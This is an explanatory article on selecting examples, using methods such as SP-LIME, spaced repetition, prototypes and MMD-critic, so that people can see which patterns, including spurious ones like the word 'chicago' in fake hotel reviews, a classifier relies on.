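# Choosing Examples That Show People What a Classifier Has Learned, Including Its Spurious Patterns

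## What a classifier's patterns are and why people are shown examples of them

A classifier is a computer program that assigns inputs to categories, called labels. A spam filter, for example, labels each email "spam" or "not spam". The properties of the input that the classifier uses in its calculation, such as which words an email contains, are its features. A learning algorithm, rather than a person, sets the rule that leads from features to label. Developers collect inputs whose labels they already know, called the training set, and the algorithm adjusts the classifier until it labels most of them correctly. The classifier ends up with many patterns, which are regular links between a feature and a label, and usually no one has inspected them. One way to identify these patterns is to study a few well-chosen inputs together with the classifier's answers. Research on how to choose the inputs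 draws on machine learning and on the psychology of how people learn from examples.

Developers normally judge a classifier by its held-out accuracy. They set aside part of the labelled data, the test set, before training, and afterwards measure what share of it the classifier labels correctly. This reveals when a classifier has merely memorised its training set, but not when it relies on a peculiarity that the training and test sets share because they came from the same collection.

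### The hotel reviews and the word "chicago"

A widely used set of hotel reviews contains such a peculiarity. For *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011) needed reviews they knew to be fake, so they paid 400 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, one dollar each to praise one of 20 popular Chicago hotels. Each worker received the hotel's name and website and was told to imagine that a boss in the marketing department wanted a review that would pass for a customer's. The researchers took 400 truthful five-star reviews of the same hotels from TripAdvisor, excluding first-time reviewers because they considered them more likely to be spammers. Two years later, Ott, Cardie and Hancock added negative reviews by a similar method in *Negative Deceptive Opinion Spam*, for a total of 800 genuine reviews and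 800 deceptive ones by people who had not stayed at the hotel.

People are bad at telling deceptive reviews from truthful ones. Three student volunteers judged 160 of the positive reviews and got 62, 57 and 53 per cent right, where guessing would give 50. Ott and colleagues' best classifier reached 89.8 per cent. It was linear, meaning that it gave every feature a weight, added up the weights of the features present and decided by the total. Its top sign of deception was the word "chicago". "Luxury", "vacation" and "husband" also counted towards deception, while "location", "floor", "bathroom" and "small" counted towards truth.

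Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, attribute the link between "chicago" and fake reviews to imagination. Someone who invents a stay falls back on the name of the city, while a real guest would mention particular places. Two sample reviews from Ott and colleagues fit this account. The guest calls the hotel "The James" and likes the walk to the sights. The paid writer calls it "the James Chicago Hotel" and promises to come back both to Chicago and to "the James Chicago". Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, add a simpler reason: the paid writers were writing about hotels in Chicago. The word "chicago" marks an invented stay only because of where the researchers gathered their data, though vagueness about places might mark one anywhere.

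In reviews of New York hotels, the word "Chicago" could mislead the classifier in two ways. A paid writer would pad a fake review with "New York" instead, so the classifier would miss the cue it relies on. A real guest might compare the room with one in Chicago, which Lai and colleagues point out is a specific use of the word rather than a vague one, but the classifier would still treat it as evidence that the review is fake.

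Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, trained a word-based classifier on the 1,600 Chicago reviews and tested it on 480 reviews of hotels in Houston, New York and Los Angeles. Its F1 score, which balances missed fakes against false alarms, was 0.88 in Chicago and 0.70 in the other cities, where it caught only about 60 per cent of the fakes. When they trained a classifier on the other three cities instead, the names of those cities were among the strongest signs of deception. The lower score outside Chicago can't be attributed to "chicago" alone, because other local words stop working too. For example, "Michigan" is a sign of a genuine review in Chicago, presumably because guests mention Michigan Avenue, and should be of little use in Houston. However, the broader habit of mentioning hotel and city names does seem to apply in other cities. Qu and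 colleagues scored each review for how well it fitted nine habits described in words, including this one. Adding those scores to the word features raised accuracy in the other cities from 74.0 to 77.9 per cent.

A pattern is *genuine* if it still predicts the label in the situations where the model or the person will use it. It is *spurious* if it predicts the label in the training data but fails when the conditions under which the data were collected no longer hold. Nobody can tell the two apart by inspecting the classifier alone, because the difference depends on the intended use. For example, "Chicago" is genuine for further reviews that paid strangers write of Chicago hotels, but spurious for reviews of New York hotels.

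Even a pattern with a plausible psychological explanation has such limits. In *Towards a General Rule for Identifying Deceptive Opinion Spam* (Li, Ott and colleagues, 2014), hotel employees wrote the fakes, and a lack of spatial detail no longer distinguished these from genuine reviews, as one would expect when the writers know the hotel. Patterns may also fail to carry over between sets of reviews of hotels in the same city. *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?* (Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2013) applied the word-based method to reviews of Chicago hotels that the website Yelp had filtered out as suspicious. Accuracy was about 68 per cent, against about 88 on the paid workers' reviews. Yelp's filter makes mistakes, so wrong labels may account for part of the difference, but the paper also found that the filtered reviews used much the same words as the unfiltered ones.

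Held-out accuracy did not reveal any of this. Ott and colleagues tested more strictly than most, always using hotels absent from the training set, but all of those hotels were in Chicago.

### Attributions, and why one explained prediction is not enough

The weights of a linear word classifier can be read from a list. Most modern classifiers can't be read this way, so researchers use feature attribution, which scores each part of an input, such as a word or a region of an image, by how much it contributed to the prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced a well-known attribution method called LIME. To explain the label of one review, LIME makes many copies of it, each with a random selection of words deleted. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability of a label such as "deceptive". It also gives each copy a weight that shrinks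 with its distance from the original review. It then fits a linear model to these results, using no more than a fixed number of words, such as ten. If f(z) is the classifier's output on a copy z, g(z) is the linear model's output and π(z) is the copy's weight, LIME chooses the g that minimizes the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² over all the copies. The coefficients of g are the attributions. LIME only needs to run the classifier, so it works without access to the classifier's internals.

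Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 per cent held-out accuracy. Explaining one message was enough to reveal a problem, because the important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those belonged to the atheism class.

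No single example can fully describe a classifier, because an attribution is local, meaning it covers only the classifier's behaviour near one input. Even in a linear classifier, where "chicago" has the same weight in every review, explaining one review doesn't reveal the weights of the thousands of words that aren't in it. In a non-linear classifier, the same word may matter in one sentence and hardly at all in the next, and LIME's linear approximation may be poor even close to the input.

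*EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) shows how badly an example can mislead people about a classifier, in this case one of film reviews. In one positive review, the word "memorable" had an attribution of 0.48 on a scale from −1 to 1, and "for" had almost none. A reader might well conclude that strongly positive words get high scores and that function words get none. Zhou and colleagues tested the first conclusion on other reviews, using the rule that words more positive than "memorable" score at least 0.48. The rule held for 3.1 per cent of such words. To make it hold for 90 per cent, they had to widen the range to between −0.01 and 1, which is too wide to be very informative. More than a third of function words had scores too large to ignore.

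The budget, the number of examples a person is willing to look at, is small. Lai and colleagues used ten in their tutorials so that a session would fit into half an hour. Choosing those ten requires a rule, and one family of rules uses the attributions themselves. The reason for showing examples rather than a table of weights is psychological: people ordinarily use cases to understand things and to make their point, according to *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, a survey by Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023). The main hazard, according to the survey, is that people may focus on the wrong shared feature. Given two objects that are both red and round, a person may think the colour matters when the model relies on the shape.

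### Emulating and discovering

What people can learn from a set of examples depends on how their knowledge of the task compares with what the model has learned. Lai and colleagues distinguish two modes. In the *emulating* mode, people supply the correct answers and the model imitates them, as in recognising objects in photographs. In the *discovering* mode, the labels come from events in the world, such as whether a defendant released on bail committed a crime or whether the writer of a hotel review had stayed there. The model may then pick up patterns that people do not know and may outperform them, as it does on the hotel reviews. The two modes are ends of a continuum, since a novice can still discover new patterns in a model that emulates experts.

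In the emulating mode, people use examples to debug the model. They can already recognise a cat, for instance, so they look at the examples to find out whether the model recognises cats for sensible reasons. The newsgroup classifier is close to this case. Any reader can tell that the word "Posting" is not evidence of atheism, so the flaw is obvious once someone points it out.

In the discovering mode, people study examples to learn what the model has found, which may make them better at the task. Lai and colleagues hope that people will also spot spurious patterns and allow for them, but this is much harder than in debugging, because people lack the knowledge they would need to tell an insight from an accident. A strange-looking pattern may be either, and Chen and colleagues treat "chicago" as both. In one passage it is a signal that common sense rules out, so a prediction based on it deserves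 suspicion. In the next it is a counterintuitive finding from which people could learn how invented reviews differ from real ones. Both readings are defensible, and highlighting the word doesn't show which is right.

### Four goals for a set of examples

Helping people "understand the model" with examples can mean at least four things. Chen and colleagues reviewed 32 papers that had tested explanations on people. They found that in every measure of understanding, people tried to work out one of three things about an input x: the model's label g(x), the true label f(x), or whether the two differ.

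*Predicting the model* means working out g(x). An experimenter hides the model's answer, asks the person to guess it, and counts the matches. The resulting score, called the person's fidelity, doesn't depend on whether the model was right. *Doing the task* means working out f(x), for example telling fake reviews from real ones, with or without the model's help. *Catching the model's errors* means working out whether f(x) and g(x) differ. When there are only two labels and the person can see the model's answer, doing the task and catching errors are the same goal, because a person who knows that "deceptive" is wrong also knows that the review is genuine. The two goals differ when the person has to work alone. A fourth goal, *repairing the model*, matters mostly to developers, who want to change g as well as know where it fails.

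Chen and colleagues suggest that a doctor or a judge mainly wants to do the task better, while a loan applicant may care more about how the model decides and whether it has made a mistake that would justify an appeal.

Success at one goal, such as predicting a model's answers, does not guarantee success at the next, such as spotting its errors. Chen and colleagues imagine an alien who knows no human language and has to sort articles by topic. The explanations highlight "basketball" whenever the model answers "sports", so the alien soon learns to predict the model's answer for any article that contains that string of symbols. If the model also puts an article about the finances of a basketball factory under "sports", the alien predicts this answer correctly but cannot tell that it is wrong. A person who has memorised "chicago means deceptive" has much the same problem with a review from New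 York.

Chen and colleagues give a general argument for this. An explanation computed from the model alone contains no information about the truth beyond what is already in the model's answer. It can therefore help a person predict the model, but once the person can see the answer, it cannot help them do the task or catch errors unless they have some relevant knowledge. They assume that the model's answer is already the best it can give, and their argument covers single cases, not what someone might learn over many. People do have knowledge of their own, so in practice examples can help them catch errors, but only where the examples connect with something they already know or can find out.

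Repairing a classifier requires knowing still more about its patterns. Someone who has seen "Posting" highlighted knows that the newsgroup classifier is unsound and can delete the message headers from the data. But Ribeiro and colleagues report that a classifier trained without the headers learns the names of frequent posters, which would be no more useful than the headers for classifying messages from elsewhere.

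## Choosing examples that cover the features the model relies on

The word "Posting" was so common in the newsgroup messages that more than nine in ten random sets of ten messages would include it. A word that appears in one message in a hundred would turn up in fewer than one in ten such sets, so finding less common patterns requires choosing examples more carefully. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a rule called submodular pick, or SP-LIME when LIME supplies the attributions, which aims to select a small set of examples whose explanations together contain as many of the features that matter to the classifier as possible.

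### Submodular pick, step by step

The method first explains every candidate example and puts the attributions into a matrix W, with a row for each example and a column for each feature. The entry Wᵢⱼ is the absolute value of feature j's attribution in example i, so evidence for "deceptive" and evidence for "genuine" count equally. If an explanation lists only ten words, every other entry in its row is zero.

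Each feature then gets a global importance, which is the square root of its column's sum:

Iⱼ = √(W₁ⱼ + W₂ⱼ + … + Wₙⱼ)

A feature that affects many predictions gets a high importance, but because of the square root, importance grows more slowly than the number of predictions. If two words matter equally in every review where they appear, one that appears in 100 reviews has ten times the importance of one that appears in a single review. Several less common words can therefore have more total importance than one very common word.

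The coverage of a set of examples V is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of its explanations:

c(V) = the sum of Iⱼ over every feature j for which Wᵢⱼ > 0 in some example i of V

Each feature counts once, no matter how many of the chosen examples contain it. The task is to find the set with the highest coverage within the budget B. Trying every set is impractical because there are too many. Lai and colleagues chose ten examples from a training set of 1,280 hotel reviews, which allows about 3 × 10²⁴ sets. Submodular pick uses a greedy search instead. It starts with the example that has the highest coverage by itself, then repeatedly adds the example that raises total coverage the most until it has used up the budget. Choosing ten of the 1,280 reviews this way takes fewer than 13,000 comparisons.

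Five invented hotel reviews show how this works. Reviews 1 to 3 are fake, and reviews 4 and 5 are genuine. To keep the arithmetic simple, every non-zero attribution is 1. "Chicago" appears in four explanations, so its importance is √4 = 2. "I", "husband" and "floor" each appear in two, so each has an importance of √2 ≈ 1.41. "Bathroom" appears in one, so its importance is 1. The budget is two reviews.

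| Review | Words in its explanation | Gain as first choice | Gain after review 2 | Gain after reviews 2 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fake) | chicago, I | 3.41 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (fake) | chicago, I, husband | 4.83 | chosen | chosen |
| 3 (fake) | chicago, husband | 3.41 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 (genuine) | bathroom, floor | 2.41 | 2.41 | chosen |
| 5 (genuine) | chicago, floor | 3.41 | 1.41 | 0 |

The search picks review 2 and then review 4, which together cover all five words. Review 4 had the lowest coverage of any review at the start, but review 2 covers neither of its two words.

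Review 5 is the only genuine review that contains "chicago", but it now adds no coverage. It is a conflict case, an example that contains a spurious feature but doesn't have the label that usually goes with it. Someone who studies reviews 2 and 4 sees "chicago" once, in a fake review, and has no reason to doubt the connection. A larger budget would not help, because reviews 1, 3 and 5 all have a gain of zero and the rule doesn't rank any of them above the others. The coverage formula doesn't use true or predicted labels, so it doesn't give priority to examples that contradict a pattern or that the classifier gets wrong. In the tutorials of Lai and colleagues, the classifier had labelled all of the selected examples correctly.

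### Why the greedy search comes close to the best set

Coverage has diminishing returns. An example never adds more to a large set than to a smaller set contained in it, because the larger set already covers every feature the smaller one does. Review 5 would add 3.41 at first, then 1.41, then 0. Mathematicians call a function with this property submodular, which is where the method gets its name.

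This property limits how badly the greedy search can do. Let OPT be the coverage of the best possible set of B examples, and let c be the search's coverage so far. Adding all B of the best examples would bring coverage to at least OPT, a gain of at least OPT − c. Because of diminishing returns, their separate gains must add up to at least that much, so at least one of them would gain at least (OPT − c)/B. The search picks the example with the largest gain, so it does at least as well. Each step therefore closes at least 1/B of the remaining gap, and after B steps the shortfall is at most (1 − 1/B)ᴮ of OPT. This bound is 25 per cent for a budget of two, 35 per cent for a budget of ten, and never more than 1/e, or about 37 per cent, so the greedy search always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible coverage.

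Greedy search usually does much better. *ExplainReduce* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) studied a related problem, covering cases rather than features. When it chose five of 100 LIME explanations, the greedy search reached on average 97 to 99 per cent of the best coverage, depending on the dataset. The search is therefore a minor concern compared with the choice of what to cover.

### A test with simulated users

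Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether submodular pick helps expose spurious features by having simulated users choose between two classifiers that labelled reviews of books or DVDs as positive or negative. The researchers added ten artificial features to the reviews. In the training and validation reviews, each feature appeared in 10 per cent of one class and 20 per cent of the other. In the test reviews, it appeared in 10 per cent of both classes, so a classifier that relied on it lost accuracy there.

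They then trained pairs of random forests, classifiers that combine many decision trees, until the two were within 0.1 per cent of each other in validation accuracy but at least 5 per cent apart in accuracy on the test reviews. The simulated user therefore could not tell from validation accuracy which was better. The user examined the explanations of B validation reviews and marked every planted feature in them as untrustworthy. A program counted how many of each classifier's predictions depended on the marked features, and the user chose the classifier with fewer such predictions.

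Across 800 runs, LIME with submodular pick identified the better classifier more reliably than any other combination of attribution and selection method. Its advantage over LIME with randomly chosen reviews was especially large when the user saw only a few reviews. *Nothing Else Matters*, also from 2016, reports a similar advantage on two tabular datasets, one of them about hospital readmissions. It used both linear models and if-then rules as explanations, and with submodular pick, the chosen explanations applied to many more unseen cases at the same level of precision.

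The simulated users recognised every planted feature on sight and never suspected a useful one, which real people often cannot do. The test therefore shows that submodular pick shows users spurious features, but not that people would recognise them as spurious. With human subjects, the advantage of submodular pick has been less consistent. The planted features were also fairly common. A spurious feature that affects only a few predictions has a small column sum, so submodular pick may not choose an example that reveals it.

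### Showing important features more than once

Submodular pick avoids repetition, but people remember things better when they see them several times at intervals. Lai and colleagues therefore adapted the objective to spaced repetition for their tutorials, so that a feature counts only if its last appearance is at least three positions after its first, for example in the first and fourth reviews. The score is still the sum of the importances of the features that count.

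The order of the reviews now matters. In the order 2, 4, 5, 1, "chicago" and "I" both appear in the first and fourth positions, for a score of 3.41. In the order 2, 1, 4, 5, the two appearances of "I" are next to each other, so only "chicago" counts and the score is 2. "Bathroom" never counts, because it appears in only one review.

The first review in any sequence adds nothing to the objective, because each of its features has appeared only once. The second and third add nothing either, because no two positions are yet three apart. Review 1 has a gain of 0 at the start but 3.41 after reviews 2, 4 and 5. Under diminishing returns a gain can never rise, so the objective is not submodular. The argument for the guarantee relied on the separate gains of the best examples adding up to at least their joint gain, but here every separate gain is zero at the start, however large the joint gain.

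This can seriously harm a greedy search that adds one review at a time, because the search has nothing to guide its first three choices. Suppose the budget is four and it starts with reviews 4, 5 and 1. Whichever review it adds next, no feature will have appearances three positions apart, so the final score is 0 when 3.41 was possible. Such a search therefore can't be guaranteed to reach any fixed fraction of the best score. Lai and colleagues state the 1 − 1/e guarantee for SP-LIME only.

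*Submodularity on Hypergraphs* (2018) points out that most of the theory concerns sets rather than sequences. For sequences, *Ordered Submodularity and its Applications to Diversifying Recommendations* (2022) proves that a greedy search reaches at least half the best possible score if the score has an ordered form of diminishing returns. The spaced-repetition objective must lack this property, because the greedy search above ended with a score of 0.

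A greedy search can still work well without diminishing returns. *Teaching Multiple Concepts to a Forgetful Learner* (2018) describes a simulated learner whose gains from repeated lessons also rose at first. With 15 lessons on three concepts, the greedy schedule resembled the best possible one and beat a fixed rotation. But that search began with the concepts that were easiest to retain, so the gains it compared evidently differed from the start. To avoid starting a spaced-repetition search without such differences, a designer could score whole sequences and swap reviews between positions.

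Repetition also makes it possible to select review 5, since a second review containing "chicago" now adds some value. But another fake review containing the word would add just as much, so a conflict case would be selected only by chance.

### Dependence on the attribution method

Both objectives take the attributions as given, so a feature that the attribution method misses can't contribute to coverage. To measure how often this happens, Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers that used at most ten features for any one review, so they knew which features an explanation should include. LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of these features on average. Another method, Parzen, which takes gradients of a smoothed approximation to the classifier, recovered far fewer. In the test with simulated users, choices based on Parzen's explanations were only slightly better than guessing, even when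 submodular pick selected the examples.

Even with the same data, the choice of examples also depends on the model and the attribution method. Lai and colleagues compared a linear classifier of hotel reviews with BERT, a neural network for text. The two relied on different words, so they produced different tutorials. BERT's tutorial also changed depending on whether the attributions came from LIME or from the network's attention weights, internal numbers that control how much each word contributes to the next stage of processing. Anyone building such a set could run the selection with two attribution methods and check which features appear in only one of the results.

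Some information disappears even when the attributions are accurate. A non-linear classifier may treat "small" as a sign of a genuine review in one sentence and of a fake in another. Since W doesn't record whether an attribution is positive or negative, one example is enough to cover the word, and the person sees only one of its two roles. A tiny attribution also counts as full coverage, so without a limit on the number of words per explanation, long reviews would have a large advantage because they contain more words.

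### Images, whose parts have no shared names

Coverage only makes sense if examples share features. Reviews can share a word such as "Chicago", but LIME divides an image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and a patch in one photograph has no counterpart in the next. If every patch had its own column in W, no two images would share a feature, and submodular pick would rank images by their own attributions alone. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested comparing patches by properties such as colour but left this to future work.

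One solution is to name the patches. Rathore and Tadepalli (2025), in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, start with a limited number of images in which people have labelled parts such as "head", "wing" and "beak". For each new image, their program finds a similar labelled image, matches the patches of the two using a neural network's features, and copies the labels across. It then looks for the smallest sets of patches that keep the classifier's score for the right class at 90 per cent or more of the original when everything else is blurred. Each set becomes a list of parts, and a greedy search picks the lists that account for the most images. The copied labels were right for about 84 per cent of patches, averaged over 158 categories.

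This makes images comparable, but only in terms of parts that someone has labelled. If a classifier recognises a bird by the branch it sits on, the branch appears in the explanation only as "background", because all backgrounds share that label. In a second version that describes how parts are arranged, Rathore and Tadepalli removed the background because they considered it uninformative, although it may be the most informative part of the image for someone looking for spurious patterns.

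In *Finding Representative Interpretations on Convolutional Neural Networks*, Lam, Chu and colleagues group images that the classifier handles in the same way, without having to name the features it uses. The later layers of the networks they studied divide images with boundaries made of many flat pieces. Starting from one image, a greedy search combines a few of these pieces to enclose a region around it, ideally with as many other images with the same predicted label as possible and few or none with a different one. Each region has one formula for computing heat maps, which show the areas of its images that matter to the classifier. For a network that classified faces as male or female, the heat maps consistently marked the eyes and eyebrows of similar female faces.

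To test the heat maps, the researchers kept only the most important 20 per cent of the pixels in new images and measured how far the network's score fell. On all four datasets, it fell less than it did with four rival methods. The heat maps could also reveal a background pattern without anyone having to name it first. But the method explains a group around one given image and doesn't choose which groups to show. For the tests, the researchers chose the groups by clustering the images, with ten clusters per class.

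### How many examples to show

Ten examples with ten words each can cover at most 100 features, and hotel reviews contain thousands of different words. A simple way to choose the number of examples is to calculate what share of the total importance each number covers. In the five-review example, one review covers 67 per cent and two cover everything, so a third review would add no coverage. More examples also take more effort to read, and *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) notes that every additional explanation may make the whole harder to understand.

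Seppäläinen and colleagues measured how well a small set of local explanations can replace a full one. They treated each explanation as a simple model that can make predictions for other cases, and chose a few that together reproduced the original model's outputs. On most of their twelve datasets, about five explanations matched or nearly matched a full set of 500, and adding more helped little. This is encouraging when people can view only a few examples, but a program chose which of the five to apply to each new case, and a person would have to make that choice alone. The result also concerns average error, which hardly changes if the set leaves out a spurious pattern that affects only a few cases.

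SP-LIME needs an explanation for every candidate example before it can choose, which *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) calls a major challenge. On the laptop that Ribeiro and colleagues used in 2016, LIME took up to three seconds to explain one prediction from a random forest and about ten minutes for one from a large image network. At those speeds, explaining 1,280 reviews takes about an hour and 1,280 images about nine days. Seppäläinen and colleagues found that a random sample of 500 explanations was usually enough to choose from. However, a sample of that size has a roughly 60 per cent chance of missing a pattern that occurs in one case in a thousand.

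### Choosing examples with different attributions

Examples that cover many features may still be similar to one another. *Optimal Piecewise Local-Linear Approximations* (2018) measured the average distance from each chosen example to its nearest neighbour in sets of four. The distance between attributions was 0.63 for submodular pick and 0.60 for random choice. The distance between feature values was smaller for submodular pick (3.20) than for random choice (3.75). The paper's own selection method had the largest distances on both measures, at 0.68 and 3.80.

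Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Alike Parts*, bring attributions into the choice of prototypes, which are real examples chosen because they are typical of a class or cluster. Many prototype methods, including those based on kernels (mathematical measures of similarity), compare the inputs and ignore the attributions. Karolczak and Stefanowski start from a standard objective that places every training case x close to its nearest prototype p, and add a second term. Their method minimises the sum, over all training cases, of

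the smallest value of d(x, p) + β × fi(x, p) among the prototypes p

Here d is a distance, which for random forests is small when many trees send both cases to the same leaf. The term fi measures how closely the attributions of x and p agree, for instance by multiplying them feature by feature and summing the results. β sets the weight of this term.

The method minimises the sum, so it penalises agreement between a case and its prototype. When most cases rely on the same few features, this favours prototypes that rely on different features. The formula doesn't compare prototypes with each other, so any diversity among them is a side effect. The penalty also fits poorly with the paper's other proposal, to highlight the important features that a case and its prototype share.

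In practice, the added term brought out further features. On a diabetes dataset, age became an important feature of at least one prototype only after the researchers added the term. They also measured fidelity, here the share of new cases in which the nearest prototype's label matches the classifier's answer. Across six tabular datasets and three ways of choosing prototypes, the term tended to improve fidelity, but the results were mixed and the improvement was not statistically significant at the usual level (p ≈ 0.068). Even this may be too favourable, because the researchers report the settings that gave the highest fidelity on the test data, and the new term adds settings to adjust.

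The attribution method again made a large difference. For one way of choosing prototypes on an apple-quality dataset, fidelity was 0.787 without the new term. It rose to 0.846 with attributions from Tree Interpreter and fell to 0.611 with attributions from Tree SHAP. Karolczak and Stefanowski have not yet tested whether highlighting shared features helps people understand the classifier.

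## Choosing typical, atypical and influential training examples

Submodular pick can only cover features that an attribution method has scored. A designer can instead start with the training examples and choose typical ones, unusual ones that the typical ones represent badly, or influential ones, whose removal would markedly change the classifier's predictions. Typical and unusual examples describe the data, or the classifier's representation of the data, while influential examples show which training data led to a prediction.

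### Prototypes as a covering problem

A good set of prototypes, according to Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype selection for interpretable classification*, gives every training example a nearby prototype of its own class and no nearby prototype of another class, using as few prototypes as possible. A prototype "covers" an example if the distance between them is less than a radius ε. The method looks for the prototypes with the lowest total cost, which has three parts:

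- 1 for each training example that no prototype of its own class covers
- 1 for each time a prototype covers an example of another class
- λ for each prototype

Bien and Tibshirani generally set λ to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, so that it only breaks ties between equally good sets. The task is a variant of set cover, the problem of finding the smallest collection of sets that together contain every item. As with submodular pick, a greedy search gives an approximate answer. Each step adds the prototype with the largest gain, which is the number of examples it newly covers, minus the number it wrongly covers, minus λ. The search stops when no gain is positive. Since the search picks prototypes one at a time, someone who has time to look at only ten can take the first ten.

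Suppose four fake reviews lie at 0, 1, 2 and 9 on a line and one genuine review lies at 1.2, where distance measures how much two reviews differ. Let the radius be 1.5 and λ be 1/5. The search first picks the fake review at 1, which covers three fakes and wrongly covers the genuine review, for the largest available gain of 3 − 1 − 0.2 = 1.8. It then adds the fake at 9, which covers only itself, for a gain of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. It leaves out the genuine review, which would cover itself but wrongly cover three fakes, for a gain of 1 − 3 − 0.2 = −2.2.

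A genuine review that resembles fakes, perhaps because it mentions Chicago, is a conflict case, and the second penalty makes it less likely to be chosen. The prototypes chosen from 7,291 US Postal Service images of handwritten digits show the same effect. They included sevens with and without a serif, but no sevens that looked much like a 1. They also included many more zeros than ones, because people write zeros in more varied ways. Such a set is a good guide to how people write each digit, but it shows little about where the classes overlap.

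### Prototypes and criticisms from MMD-critic

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) argue in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!* that prototypes alone are rarely enough for complex data. Their method, MMD-critic, adds criticisms, which are real examples that the prototypes represent badly. It measures similarity with a kernel, typically a function k(x, y) that equals 1 when x and y are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart.

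The method chooses prototypes whose distribution resembles that of the whole dataset. It compares the two with the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD² = (average similarity within the data) − 2 × (average similarity between the data and the prototypes) + (average similarity within the prototypes)

These averages include each point's similarity to itself. The first term doesn't depend on the choice of prototypes. The second rewards prototypes that are close to many examples, and the third penalises prototypes that are close to one another. A greedy search adds one prototype at a time, choosing the one that makes MMD² smallest.

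To find criticisms, the method uses the witness function:

f(x) = (average similarity of x to the data) − (average similarity of x to the prototypes)

The prototypes under-represent the region around x when f(x) is large and positive, and over-represent it when f(x) is large and negative. Lloyd and Ghahramani (2015), in *Statistical Model Criticism using Kernel Two Sample Tests*, had already used this function to find where a statistical model misrepresents data. MMD-critic picks the examples outside the prototype set where f is furthest from zero, and an extra term favours criticisms that differ from one another.

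Take the points 0, 1, 2 and 9 again, now without the genuine review and with the kernel exp(−|x − y|).

| Point | Average similarity to all four points | MMD² if it is the only prototype | Witness value if 1 is the prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.376 | 0.61 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.434 | 0.49 | already chosen |
| 2 | 0.376 | 0.61 | 0.008 |
| 9 | 0.250 | 0.86 | 0.250 |

The best single prototype is 1. The point 9 has almost no similarity to it (about 0.0003), but its average similarity to the data is 0.25 because it is one of the four data points and is identical to itself. This gives 9 by far the largest witness value, so it becomes the criticism. With a budget of two prototypes, however, the search would choose 9 as the second prototype, because adding it lowers MMD² to 0.17, compared with 0.23 for adding 0 or 2. Whether an example counts as typical or atypical can therefore depend on the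 number of prototypes.

Kim and colleagues proved that under certain conditions the prototype score is submodular, which gives the greedy search the same 63 per cent guarantee as submodular pick. One strict condition, listed in Jitkrittum's slides on the paper (2017), is that the similarity between two different points is at most 1/(n³ + 2n² − 2n − 3) of a point's similarity to itself. For four points this limit is 1/85, which the example above exceeds, and for 1,000 points it is about one in a billion. Xplique's *MMDCritic*, the documentation of a software version, recommends the Gaussian kernel because it meets the requirement, but only a very narrow Gaussian kernel does, and the guarantee doesn't apply to a wider one. With such a narrow kernel, hardly any two examples count as similar and no example is much more typical than another.

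ProtoDash, a later method, also gives each prototype a weight of zero or more and chooses the weights that bring the weighted prototypes closest to the data. In the four-point example, prototypes at 1 and 9 would get weights of about 0.43 and 0.25. Unlike an unweighted pair, these weights show that 1 represents more of the data than 9 does.

### The human pilot of MMD-critic

Kim and colleagues used animal photographs to test their method on people. For each question, participants saw six subgroups of one kind of animal, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and chose which one a new photograph belonged to. The study presented the subgroups in four ways, three of which used the same number of images, so including criticisms meant showing fewer prototypes.

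| What people saw for each group | Accuracy | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| A random sample | 55% | 1.31 |
| 100 images | 56% | 1.86 |

Participants were more accurate with chosen images than with either a random sample or a much larger collection. One participant said the criticisms made it easier to find the defining features within the typical images. But the study had only four participants according to the paper, and three according to Kim and colleagues' slides. Each answered 21 questions, three of them for practice. Accuracy also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 41 percentage points when participants saw only prototypes, so the 12.5-point gain from adding criticisms could easily be chance.

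The pilot also can't show whether the witness function picks better criticisms than a simpler rule would. In NIPS's published reviews of the paper (2016), one reviewer pointed out that people might have done equally well with randomly chosen criticisms, and another that the paper didn't compare the method with existing ways of finding outliers. Participants had to say which group an animal belonged to, so the pilot tested whether they had learned the categories, not whether they could predict a fallible classifier's answers.

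### Choosing the space in which to compare examples

Set cover and MMD-critic both depend on a measure of similarity, and the simplest measures compare raw inputs such as pixels or word counts. Prototypes chosen this way summarise the data, so two classifiers of hotel reviews trained on the same data get the same prototypes, even if one relies on "chicago" and the other ignores it. Poché and colleagues note that most methods select prototypes without using the model.

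To make the choice of examples depend on the model, a designer can compare inputs by their representations, the numbers the model computes internally for each input. In a neural network, these often come from one of the last layers before the output. If the network has learned to separate reviews by whether they mention Chicago, two reviews that mention it may have similar representations even though most of their words differ. Xplique's version of MMD-critic lets the user choose which layer to use.

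Kim and colleagues represented each animal photograph with 2,048 numbers from an existing image network. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021), in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, therefore read the method as explaining how that network arranges the images of a class. They add that the method contains an implicit model of what a learner infers from examples. The arrangement is informative about a classifier only if the representation comes from that classifier. The prototypes also depend on which labels are used to group the examples. Bien and Tibshirani use the true labels, but using predicted labels would give prototypes of what the classifier labels "deceptive", including examples it labels wrongly.

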